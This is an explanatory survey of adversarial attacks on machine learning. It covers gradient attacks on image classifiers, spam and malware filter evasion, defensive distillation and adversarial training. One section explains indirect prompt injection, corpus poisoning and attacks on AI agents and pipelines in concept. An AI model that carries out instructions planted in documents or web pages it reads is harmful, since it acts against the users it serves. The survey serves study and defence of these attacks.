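# Adversarial attacks on machine learning, from altered images to retrieval systems, agents and pipelines

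## What an adversarial attack is and how its success is measured

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is an attempt to make it fail by giving it an input designed for that purpose. The system may be a spam filter, a program that recognises road signs, a malware detector or an assistant that reads a user's email. An email, a retouched photograph or a web page is enough if the system handles it like any other input and produces the wrong result, so the attacker does not need to break into the computer that runs the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places these attacks in a wider field that also includes corrupting a model's training data and extracting private information from a model.

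### Classifiers, losses and gradients

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from work on classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "airplane". Programmers choose the function's general form, which has many adjustable numbers called weights, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights using examples with correct labels. The classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, that give the brightness of each pixel (one number per pixel in greyscale, three in colour).

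Most classifiers compute a probability for every label and return the most probable one. The *loss* is a number that is close to zero when the correct label gets a high probability and large when it gets a low one. Training changes the model's weights to lower the average loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and change the image to raise the loss.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input tells the attacker which way to go. It is a list with one number per pixel, and each number is the rate at which the loss would grow if that pixel became slightly brighter. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains the step with a picture of an airplane: find the direction in which the probability of "cat" increases, then push the picture a little in that direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial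 Examples*, gave a very simple recipe for an attacker who wants any wrong label:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the loss. The term ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. The result is the *perturbation* η, the change that the attacker adds to the image, and ε sets its size.

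If an image has three pixels with the values 100, 150 and 200, the gradient of the loss is (0.9, −0.02, 0.3) and ε = 8, then the perturbation is (+8, −8, +8) and the pixels become 108, 142 and 208. The second pixel changes as much as the others even though it has almost no effect on the loss, because the formula uses only the sign of each gradient component.

### The size of a perturbation

A norm expresses the size of a perturbation as a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so for the perturbation (+8, −8, +8) it is 8. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which here is √192, or about 13.9. For the perturbation (0, +12, 0), which changes only one pixel, both norms are 12. An L∞ limit of 8 allows the first perturbation and excludes the second, while an L2 limit of 13 does the opposite. The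 choice of norm therefore determines whether the attacker may change every pixel a little or a few pixels by more.

Such a limit is called a *norm bound*, and researchers write it as ε too. They usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which is why ε appears as fractions like 8/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of image classifiers, sets ε at 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so an L2 limit of 0.5 is enough to shift every number by about 2.3/255, or one number by half its full range.

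Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says the bound ε on the size of the change exists to settle what the right answer is. If the change is small enough, an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, and the tester can reuse the old label without paying a person to look at the new picture. For that purpose, ε should be as large as possible without changing the true class. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the bound guarantees nobody will see the change.

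### The threat model

A claim that a system is secure means little unless it specifies which attacker the system is secure against. A threat model describes that attacker, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, say it should cover the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without these details, a proposed defence is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

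An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, a condition that *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes as C(x^adv) = y\*, where C is the classifier, x^adv the attacker's input and y\* the label the attacker has chosen. For example, someone trying to get past a face recogniser into a guarded building must be identified as a person with access, so being mistaken for a random stranger doesn't help. Similarly, a malware author wants malicious programs to be classified as harmless and has little use for the reverse error.

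Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses access to the model's weights, which makes it possible to compute the gradient above. A black-box attack only sends inputs and observes outputs. There are many cases in between. The attacker may know the model's design but not its weights, may see probabilities or only the final label, and may have a thousand queries or ten. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" inconsistently, and asks them to state exactly how much access they allow. An attacker without the weights can also build a substitute model and attack that, hoping that the same input will fool the real target, which is called *transfer*. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A system that withstands attackers with full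 knowledge also withstands those who know less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

The limits on what an attacker can change depend on the system. For images, the usual limit is a norm bound on the change to each pixel value, which assumes that the attacker can edit the pixels directly and does not have to go through a camera. Malicious software must still run after its author has disguised it, but the author can change any number of bytes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) orders such limits from changes that no human can detect to no limit at all.

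Attacks also differ in when they occur. Data poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or edits training examples so that the model learns the wrong thing. The attacks described so far act on an already trained model through its inputs. A few methods need both, such as the backdoor, in which the attacker poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a later input contains a certain pattern.

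### Two definitions of an adversarial example

Researchers have never agreed on what an adversarial example is. In the narrow sense, it starts from an existing input that the model handles correctly. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes a sample "modified very slightly" to make a classifier err. Formally, x′ is an adversarial example if it is within distance ε of a natural input x and the model mislabels it. Many papers also require the model to label x correctly, though Carlini and colleagues note that this requirement varies.

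The broad sense doesn't require an original input. An OpenAI post with Ian Goodfellow as first author defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Goodfellow later explained that, under this definition, an adversarial example need not be a small change to an existing input. A photograph of an apple inside a mesh bag counts if the photographer chose the bag to confuse the model. He also explained that mistakes are judged against correct behaviour, for which human perception is only a stand-in. Nor does the attempt have to succeed, since the error rate on adversarial examples would otherwise be 100% by definition.

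Both senses remain in use. In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues still require the modified sample to induce an error. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of work, include any input altered under a stated constraint to deceive a model, whether or not it succeeds.

The choice of definition determines which attacks the subject includes. Suppose someone writes a web page from scratch so that an AI assistant that reads it will follow the writer's orders. There is no correctly handled original from which to measure a distance, so under the narrow definition the page is unrelated to an altered photograph. Under the broad definition, the page, the photograph and a spam message are all adversarial examples made under different constraints, and one can ask whether a test built for one measures anything about the others. That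 makes the broad definition the more useful default, but it lacks the predetermined correct answer and fixed limit on the attacker that come with a norm bound. Each new kind of system therefore needs its own account of what counts as failure and what the attacker may do.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

A classifier's ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs it labels correctly. Its *robust accuracy* is the share it still labels correctly under attack. In the strict definition given by Croce and colleagues, an input counts only if the classifier labels it correctly under every permitted perturbation. Computing this exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so testers run particular attacks and count the inputs that are still labelled correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have fooled the classifier on more inputs.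 It can therefore show that a classifier is weak, but a high value may only mean that the attacks were poor.

Suppose a classifier labels nine of ten test images correctly, and an attack then fools it on three of the nine. It still labels six of the ten correctly, so its robust accuracy is 60%. If a second attack fools it on two of those six, its robust accuracy against both attacks together is 40%, because an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under each attack.

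The *attack success rate* counts the attack's successes instead of the classifier's correct answers, and it depends on which images are included in the denominator. The first attack succeeded on three of the nine images that the classifier had got right, a rate of 33%. A tester who counts every wrong answer among all ten images reports 40%, which includes one error that no attacker caused. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for networks with heavily compressed weights, addresses the same problem by dividing robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy, which here gives 67% for the first attack.

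Attacks on systems that write text or take actions often involve no image and no ε, so the main measure is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Such systems often choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. Testers can therefore report the rate for *k* attempts, the share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* tries succeeds. If every try has an independent 10% chance of success, the rate for ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the attack instead always works in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, the rate is 10% for any number of tries. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a patient attacker will succeed, and rates for different values of *k* can't be compared directly. An attacker can also do better than the average rate because, as Goodfellow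 points out, someone who has found one input that works can send it every time.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses attacks fixed before the tester sees the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and designs or revises the attack to get past it. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. An attacker who responds to the defence can change the inputs, so the defender has no fixed distribution to train on.

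The OpenAI post illustrates the danger with a hypothetical classifier that is changed to return only its top label instead of probabilities. A tiny change to the image then usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient vanishes and a static test that relies on gradients finds no errors. Yet every image that fooled the classifier before still fools it. An attacker who understands the change trains a substitute model that does have gradients, attacks it and uses the resulting images against the original.

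Carlini and colleagues hold that testing a defence with non-adaptive attacks is of very limited use. They also require attacks to stay within the limits the defence states. If a defence claims to resist L2 perturbations up to 1.5, only a perturbation within that limit refutes the claim, although a successful attack outside it may show that the claim had little practical value. Even a good adaptive test provides limited evidence, because its result depends on the skill and patience of the people who run it.

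### Language models, retrieval, agents and pipelines

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one stretch of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security problems to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. In an *indirect prompt injection*, a third party places instructions in content that the model will read while doing a user's task, and the model may carry them out as if they came from the user.

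Many applications let a language model consult documents. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that are close together. A retriever can compute the embedding of a question and return the documents whose embeddings are nearest. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then uses those documents to answer the question. The operator can update the system's information by changing the document collection, without retraining the model, but anyone else who manages to add a document can also change that information. Planting documents for this purpose is called *corpus poisoning*. Despite the name, it doesn't change the model's weights, and it works only if the retriever returns the planted document and the model relies on it.

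An *agent* is a language model that calls tools, such as a web browser, a mail program or a command line, and acts over several steps, using the result of each step in the next. Its mistakes can be actions, such as sending a message to the wrong person or deleting a file.

A *pipeline* is a system whose components pass data to one another. For example, an assistant might shrink an uploaded picture, search a document store, run the results through a safety filter, give them to a language model and act on the answer. Because each component changes what the next one receives, an input can be harmless when the filter inspects it but harmful by the time it reaches the model. The robust accuracy of one component therefore does not determine how the whole system behaves under attack.

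## From spam filters to altered images, 2004–2014

### Finding the words that a spam filter trusts

A Bayesian spam filter learns how often each word appears in a user's spam and legitimate mail, and combines these frequencies into a score for each new message. Suppose "mortgage" is ten times as common in someone's spam as in their legitimate mail, while a colleague's surname is ten times as common in the legitimate mail. In a message with both words, the factors 10 and 1/10 multiply to 1, so the words cancel out. If the filter adds logarithms instead of multiplying factors, each word has a fixed weight, positive if it is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail, and the score is the sum of the weights. Such a filter is a *linear classifier*, and a spammer can lower a message's score by adding words with negative weights.

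The programmer Paul Graham, an early advocate of these filters, did not expect that to work. In December 2002 he argued that the most innocent words are the names of friends and terms from one's job, which differ for every recipient and which spammers cannot know. The following August, Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that spammers were trying to add such words and that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

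John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the Bayesian spam filter POPFile, showed that an attacker could discover which words help spam get past a filter. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks that he had presented at a conference at MIT in 2004. When he added random words to a short spam message without getting feedback, only 0.04% of the messages got through. He then put a web bug in each message, a remote image that the mail program loads from a server, which lets the sender see that the message has arrived. He sent 10,000 messages to a single user and trained another Bayesian filter on the added words in those that got through. This gave him a small set of words that would get spam past that user's filter.

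"Berkshire" and "Marriott" were among the words that worked. In *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list discussion from February 2004, a contributor guessed that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott there. The useful words are personal, as Graham said, but an attacker who can observe the filter's decisions doesn't need to know them beforehand. The attack was still impractical because it took 10,000 messages to one recipient and failed if the mail program didn't load remote images.

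Attacks without feedback had mixed results. Graham-Cumming reports that in 2004 Wittel and Wu got spam past the SpamBayes filter by adding 50 common English words, but failed against the CRM-114 filter. Critics objected that the test messages had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters use as evidence.

### Modelling the spammer

In 2004, *Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Standard learning algorithms assume that the data do not change in response to the classifier, but spammers rewrite their messages once a filter starts blocking them. In the game, each change to a message lowers the adversary's payoff, and getting the message accepted as legitimate raises it. The adversary's best strategy is to get the message through with the smallest loss, provided the gain exceeds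 that loss. The defender calculates this strategy in advance and chooses the best classifier against it. For example, a message that only just passes because of a few easily added words deserves extra suspicion, because altered spam would look like that.

In their spam experiments, the resulting filter greatly outperformed one trained in the usual way. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) compare the method with adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs. They also point out that real attackers may have different goals from the ones built into such games.

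Dalvi and colleagues gave their adversary perfect knowledge of the classifier. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, considered this unrealistic, and in 2005 they studied what an attacker would have to learn about a filter in order to evade it. They measured the cost of an altered message x as

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i \, |x_i - x_i^a|$$

where xᵃ is the message the spammer would ideally send and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. A feature might be the number of times a certain word occurs. The attacker needs a cheap message that the filter accepts, which may take far less information than a complete copy of the filter.

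Linear filters are easy to reverse-engineer because each feature has the same effect in every message. Suppose a message lies at the threshold between spam and legitimate mail. If the attacker adds one unit of feature A and needs two units of feature B to bring the message back to the threshold, A's weight is twice the size of B's. By repeating the comparison, the attacker learns all the relative weights and can choose the changes that most affect the filter's score while altering the message least. Lowd and Meek gave efficient algorithms for continuous features and for features that are either present or absent, and showed that they work on real spam data.

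In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Marco Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems in general along three lines. An attack is *causative* if the attacker can influence the training data and *exploratory* if the attacker can only choose inputs for a trained model. It violates *integrity* if harmful inputs pass as harmless, and *availability* if the system makes so many mistakes that legitimate users can't rely on it. It is *targeted* if it is aimed at particular inputs or users and *indiscriminate* otherwise. Graham-Cumming's attack was exploratory, violated integrity and targeted one user.

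In 2008, Blaine Nelson and colleagues gave an example of a causative attack on availability. According to their abstract, which Mason posted to the SpamBayes mailing list (*interesting paper*, 2008), an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. Mason compared this with a similar attack from 2004 and said he hadn't seen spammers use it. Later authors mostly call causative attacks *poisoning* and exploratory attacks on integrity *evasion*. The altered images that became famous in 2014 are evasion attacks.

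### Following the gradient past a malware detector

By 2010, researchers knew how to evade linear classifiers. As Biggio and Roli recount, attackers changed the words with the largest absolute weights first, and defenders responded by spreading the weights more evenly to force spammers to change more words. Many researchers expected nonlinear classifiers to be more robust. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov seemed to confirm this in 2013 with a detector for malicious PDF files. It used a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that can score an input by its similarity to selected training examples. When the SVM measured similarity with the RBF kernel, which makes the boundary between the classes curved, their most aggressive attack succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the classifier's nonlinear transformation was too hard for attackers to invert.

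The gradient makes inversion unnecessary, because it shows how each feature affects the score at the current input, whether the boundary is straight or curved. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, with Šrndić and Laskov among the authors, turned this into an attack. Let g(x) be a score that is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker solves

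$$x^* = \arg\min_x \hat{g}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

where d measures the amount of change and ĝ is either the real score or the attacker's estimate of it. The algorithm takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score, moves back to the nearest permitted point if it has gone too far, and repeats. It continues after the score has become negative, because a defender could stop a file that barely passes by shifting the threshold slightly.

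Gradient descent can get stuck where the score is flat, or move into regions without training data, where the attacker's estimate may be wrong. Biggio and colleagues therefore added an optional *mimicry* term that rewards similarity to known legitimate files. On handwritten digits, they made an SVM misclassify a 3 as a 7. Without mimicry, the altered 3 only weakly resembled a 7, while with mimicry it looked like a mixture of the two digits.

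Their main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The classifiers counted about 100 keywords that describe the objects inside a file. The attacker could only increase these counts, because adding an object to a PDF is easy but deleting one can corrupt the file. d_max was the number of added keywords. The researchers set each classifier to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files. Five to ten additions were enough to evade the linear SVM almost every time. The RBF version was harder to evade, but the attack worked on it too, especially with mimicry.

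Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because the search for evasive inputs was failing. Their scores were so flat far from the boundary that the gradient gave the algorithm almost no direction, and many attacks stopped after a few steps. Adding the mimicry term allowed these attacks to continue, and evasion rates rose.

Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who had no copy of the classifier. The attacker collected 100 files, used the real detector to label them, trained a substitute on those labels and altered files to evade the substitute. These files evaded the real detector only slightly less often than files designed with full knowledge of it. Biggio and Roli describe this as the first experiment to show *transfer*, although the attacker still knew the features and the type of classifier. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors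 were vulnerable after all.

### Small perturbations of photographs

The researchers who found the same weakness in image classifiers were trying to understand what deep neural networks learn. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. A deep network has many layers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, examined the common assumption that such a network gives nearly identical images the same label. For an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l of their choice, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that produces that label:

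$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here f is the classifier, and the last condition keeps all pixel values valid. The problem is hard to solve directly because a label changes abruptly and gives an optimiser no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a loss:

$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

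The loss is small when the network assigns a high probability to the wrong label l. The constant c determines how heavily a large perturbation is penalised. If c is too high, the image hardly changes and keeps its correct label, and if it is too low, the image changes more than necessary. The researchers solved the problem for a given c with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses successive gradients to estimate how the function curves. They then searched over c. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the aim of this search as finding the c that gives the adversarial example closest to the original image. The answer is approximate because the optimiser may miss a smaller perturbation.

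The method worked on every image tested, for every network studied. These networks included small ones for MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, and AlexNet, a deep network that classifies photographs from the large ImageNet collection. AlexNet labelled a school bus and other randomly chosen subjects as ostriches after changes that were hard to see. The average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. The method also fooled a car detector built on a network with about a billion weights.

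Random noise reduced accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations did. On MNIST, perturbations with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

The researchers then tested whether the perturbations worked on other networks. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half of the MNIST training images, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the other half. They designed perturbations of the test images against A.

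| Test images | Error of A | Error of B (same half) | Error of C (other half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Smallest perturbations that fool A (about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbations, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Network C had seen none of A's training images, yet it misclassified 43% of the images with enlarged perturbations. Adversarial examples are therefore not just accidents of one network's training. However, when the perturbations were the smallest that fooled A, C misclassified only 5.9% of the images, compared with its ordinary error rate of 2.1%.

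Szegedy and colleagues could not explain this. They suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" in the space of images that are too improbable to turn up in a test set, but so densely scattered that almost every image has one nearby. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. Multiplying the eight limits gives a factor of about 790,000. These limits allow a small change to grow enormously, but they don't prove that it will or explain why different networks make the same mistakes.

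### The linearity argument

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Their argument starts with a linear score, the sum wᵀx of all inputs multiplied by their weights. A perturbation η changes the score by wᵀη. If no input may change by more than ε, the attacker gets the largest increase by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting it where the weight is negative. Every term then pushes the score upwards. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight m, the total increase is

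$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 inputs. If m is 0.01 and each input changes by 1/255, a single brightness step, the score increases by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In a two-class model that uses the logistic function to convert scores to probabilities, this is enough to raise a probability from 5% to 95%. If the attacker chooses the signs at random, most of the changes cancel. Their typical sum grows with the square root of n, and for weights of equal size it is 0.01 × √150,528 / 255, or about 0.015. Matching the signs to the weights makes the change in score about 388 times as large, although each input changes by the same amount in both cases.

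The aligned change also depends on the number of inputs. With the same average weight and ε, an MNIST image with 784 inputs allows an aligned change of only 0.03. Training does not guarantee that the average weight stays the same as the number of inputs grows.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Near an image x, one can then approximate the loss J by a linear function with the gradient ∇ₓJ in place of the weights. The same reasoning gives the formula introduced earlier, η = ε sign(∇ₓJ), for the perturbation. They called this the *fast gradient sign method*. It needs one gradient calculation, whereas L-BFGS needs many for each value of c.

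On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the method caused a softmax classifier, which computes one linear score per label, to misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, then among the best types of neural network, misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15%. The MNIST value allows changes of a quarter of the full brightness range, but the digits stay legible because nearly every pixel is either ink or background. The CIFAR-10 value applies to rescaled images, so it isn't directly comparable with the 8/255 of later benchmarks. The researchers' best-known picture, an ImageNet photograph misclassified by the network GoogLeNet, used ε = 0.007, much smaller than the MNIST value.

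The linear view could also explain transfer. If the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact endpoint, adversarial examples fill broad regions instead of isolated pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image steadily along the fast gradient sign direction and found that the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. Networks trained for the same task also learn similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one should cause errors in another. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, which is much less linear and responds only near points it has learned, matched the maxout network's wrong label in 54.3% of such cases.

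The evidence for linearity was good but incomplete, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain all the errors that transferred. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found that a network is less linear along the fast gradient sign direction than along a random one, which contradicts the argument's central assumption. The attack can still succeed because it only requires the loss to rise far enough in that direction.

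### Two separate literatures

By the end of 2014, both groups of researchers had learned, largely independently, that attackers could use gradients to fool linear and nonlinear classifiers and that an attack on one model could work on another. The papers by Szegedy and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues cite none of the spam and malware studies described above. Biggio and Roli, who worked on the 2013 attack and so have an interest in the matter, complain that many later papers date the field from 2014. They list ideas that the newer literature rediscovered, including substitute classifiers and iterative gradient attacks.

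They say the two groups were separate because they started with different questions. Security researchers worked on spam and malware, where people were already trying to evade the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see which features of an image mattered to a network, and expected that changing the image's label would require visible changes to the object or the background. Researchers in both computer vision and security were surprised that almost invisible changes were enough, and the new work focused on that finding.

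The difference in origin also affected what each group measured. Image researchers made the smallest perturbation that changes a label part of their definition of an adversarial example, and this measure shows how sensitive a network is. Biggio and Roli object that an attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change. Someone who can add up to 50 keywords to a file will use as many as help, and will prefer an input that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting a classifier's performance against increasing amounts of permitted change, with the strongest available attack at each point. Transfer results from Szegedy and colleagues support their argument. When the perturbations were enlarged from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate of the network trained on other images rose from 5.9% to 43%.

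## Attacks and defences on image classifiers, 2015–2020

### Defensive distillation and the Carlini-Wagner attack

In 2015 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, a way of training neural networks that seemed to make adversarial examples almost impossible to find. A neural classifier computes one score per label, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Papernot and colleagues divided the logits z by a constant T, the temperature:

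$$\mathrm{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature T evens out the probabilities. If two labels have logits of 10 and 5, the more likely one gets a probability of 99.3% at T = 1 and only 51.2% at T = 100.

The developer trains a first network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for every training image. A handwritten 7, for example, might be labelled 80% seven and 20% one. A second network of the same shape learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, which the developer resets to 1 before deployment. The graded labels were meant to prevent overfitting and so remove the pockets where Szegedy and colleagues had located adversarial examples. In the original tests, the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%.

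Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation less than a year after it was introduced. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), they scaled the logits back down and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced a wrong label of their choice for 96.4% of MNIST digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Their longer paper of the following month, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explains why the older attacks had failed. To be confident at T = 100, a network has to learn logits about 100 times as large as usual. The absolute values of a distilled network's logits added up to 482 on average, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. At T = 1, logits that large give one label a probability of almost exactly 1, and the other probabilities are so small that they round to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The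 gradient also rounds to 0, so the older attacks stall even though adversarial examples still exist.

Carlini and Wagner therefore designed an attack that works on the logits directly. For an image x with n pixel values and a target label t, it solves

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

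Z(x′) is the list of logits. The inner difference is the highest logit among the other labels minus the target's logit, so it becomes negative once the target's logit is the highest. With κ = 0, the attack stops trying to increase the target's lead at that point, while a larger κ makes it continue until the target leads by κ. The formula resembles the one that Szegedy and colleagues minimized with L-BFGS, but the choice of f matters. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates, and the best produced perturbations about a third as large as the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the standard training loss and the one that earlier papers had mostly recommended. Its gradient is tiny near the original image and becomes very large as the search approaches the adversarial example, so no single value of c balances the two terms throughout the search.

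To keep pixel values valid, the L2 version of the attack replaces δ with a variable w, where δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) − x. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x + δ lies between 0 and 1 for any w. The tests of the seven candidates used 20 rounds of binary search over c, with up to 10,000 gradient steps per round. The attack also has versions for L∞ and for L0, the number of changed pixels.

All three versions of the attack succeeded on every image tested from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and were just as reliable against distilled networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For random target labels, distillation raised the average L2 perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The defence therefore had some effect, but the altered images remained very close to the originals. On MNIST, raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 did not change the size of the perturbation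 needed.

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They created images that an undefended network misclassified with high confidence (κ = 40), and all of these images also fooled the distilled network. They could not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after they corrected the logits.

### Attacks without access to the weights

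The Carlini-Wagner attack needs the weights of a network, but that network can be a substitute trained to imitate the target. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute for a PDF detector in 2013, and in 2016 Papernot and colleagues developed the idea for deep networks that an attacker can reach only by sending them images. The attacker asks the target to label a small set of images and trains a substitute on the answers. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradients to alter those images in ways that quickly change its output, has the target label the altered images, adds them to the training set and trains again. After several rounds, the substitute imitates the target near the boundaries between labels, where the attacker needs it to be accurate. Adversarial examples for the substitute often fool the target even if the two use different algorithms. Papernot and colleagues fooled random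 forests, which are collections of decision trees, with examples made for neural networks.

The success of a transfer attack depends on how closely the substitute model matches the target. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out that even two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally if training starts from different random weights. They say the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time. Surviving a transfer attack is therefore only weak evidence that a defence works.

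An attacker can also query the target directly, without a substitute. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can raise one pixel value slightly, lower it slightly, and compare the loss in the two cases. The difference approximates one entry of the gradient. Doing this for all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries per step, so practical *score-based* attacks change many pixels at once in random directions and average the results. If the target returns only its top label, a *decision-based* attack can start from an image that already has a wrong label and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. Tramèr and colleagues report that decision-based attacks can match gradient attacks if they run long enough.

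### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on images altered with the fast gradient sign method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, asked what such training should achieve, and wrote the goal as a single formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

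The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding, for an image x with label y, the permitted perturbation δ with the highest loss J. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no permitted perturbation changes the label, including any found by future attacks.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes many small steps where the fast gradient sign method takes one:

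$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\left(x_k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y)\right)\right)$$

Biggio and colleagues had already combined small gradient steps with a return to the nearest permitted point, which is what the projection Π does here. PGD starts at a random point within the bound around x and moves every pixel by α per step. It recomputes the gradient each time, so it can reverse a pixel's direction, which a single large step can't do. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and ε = 8, so it may range from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 105. With α = 2 and a positive gradient, it goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If changes in the other pixels then turn its gradient negative, it goes back down to 106.

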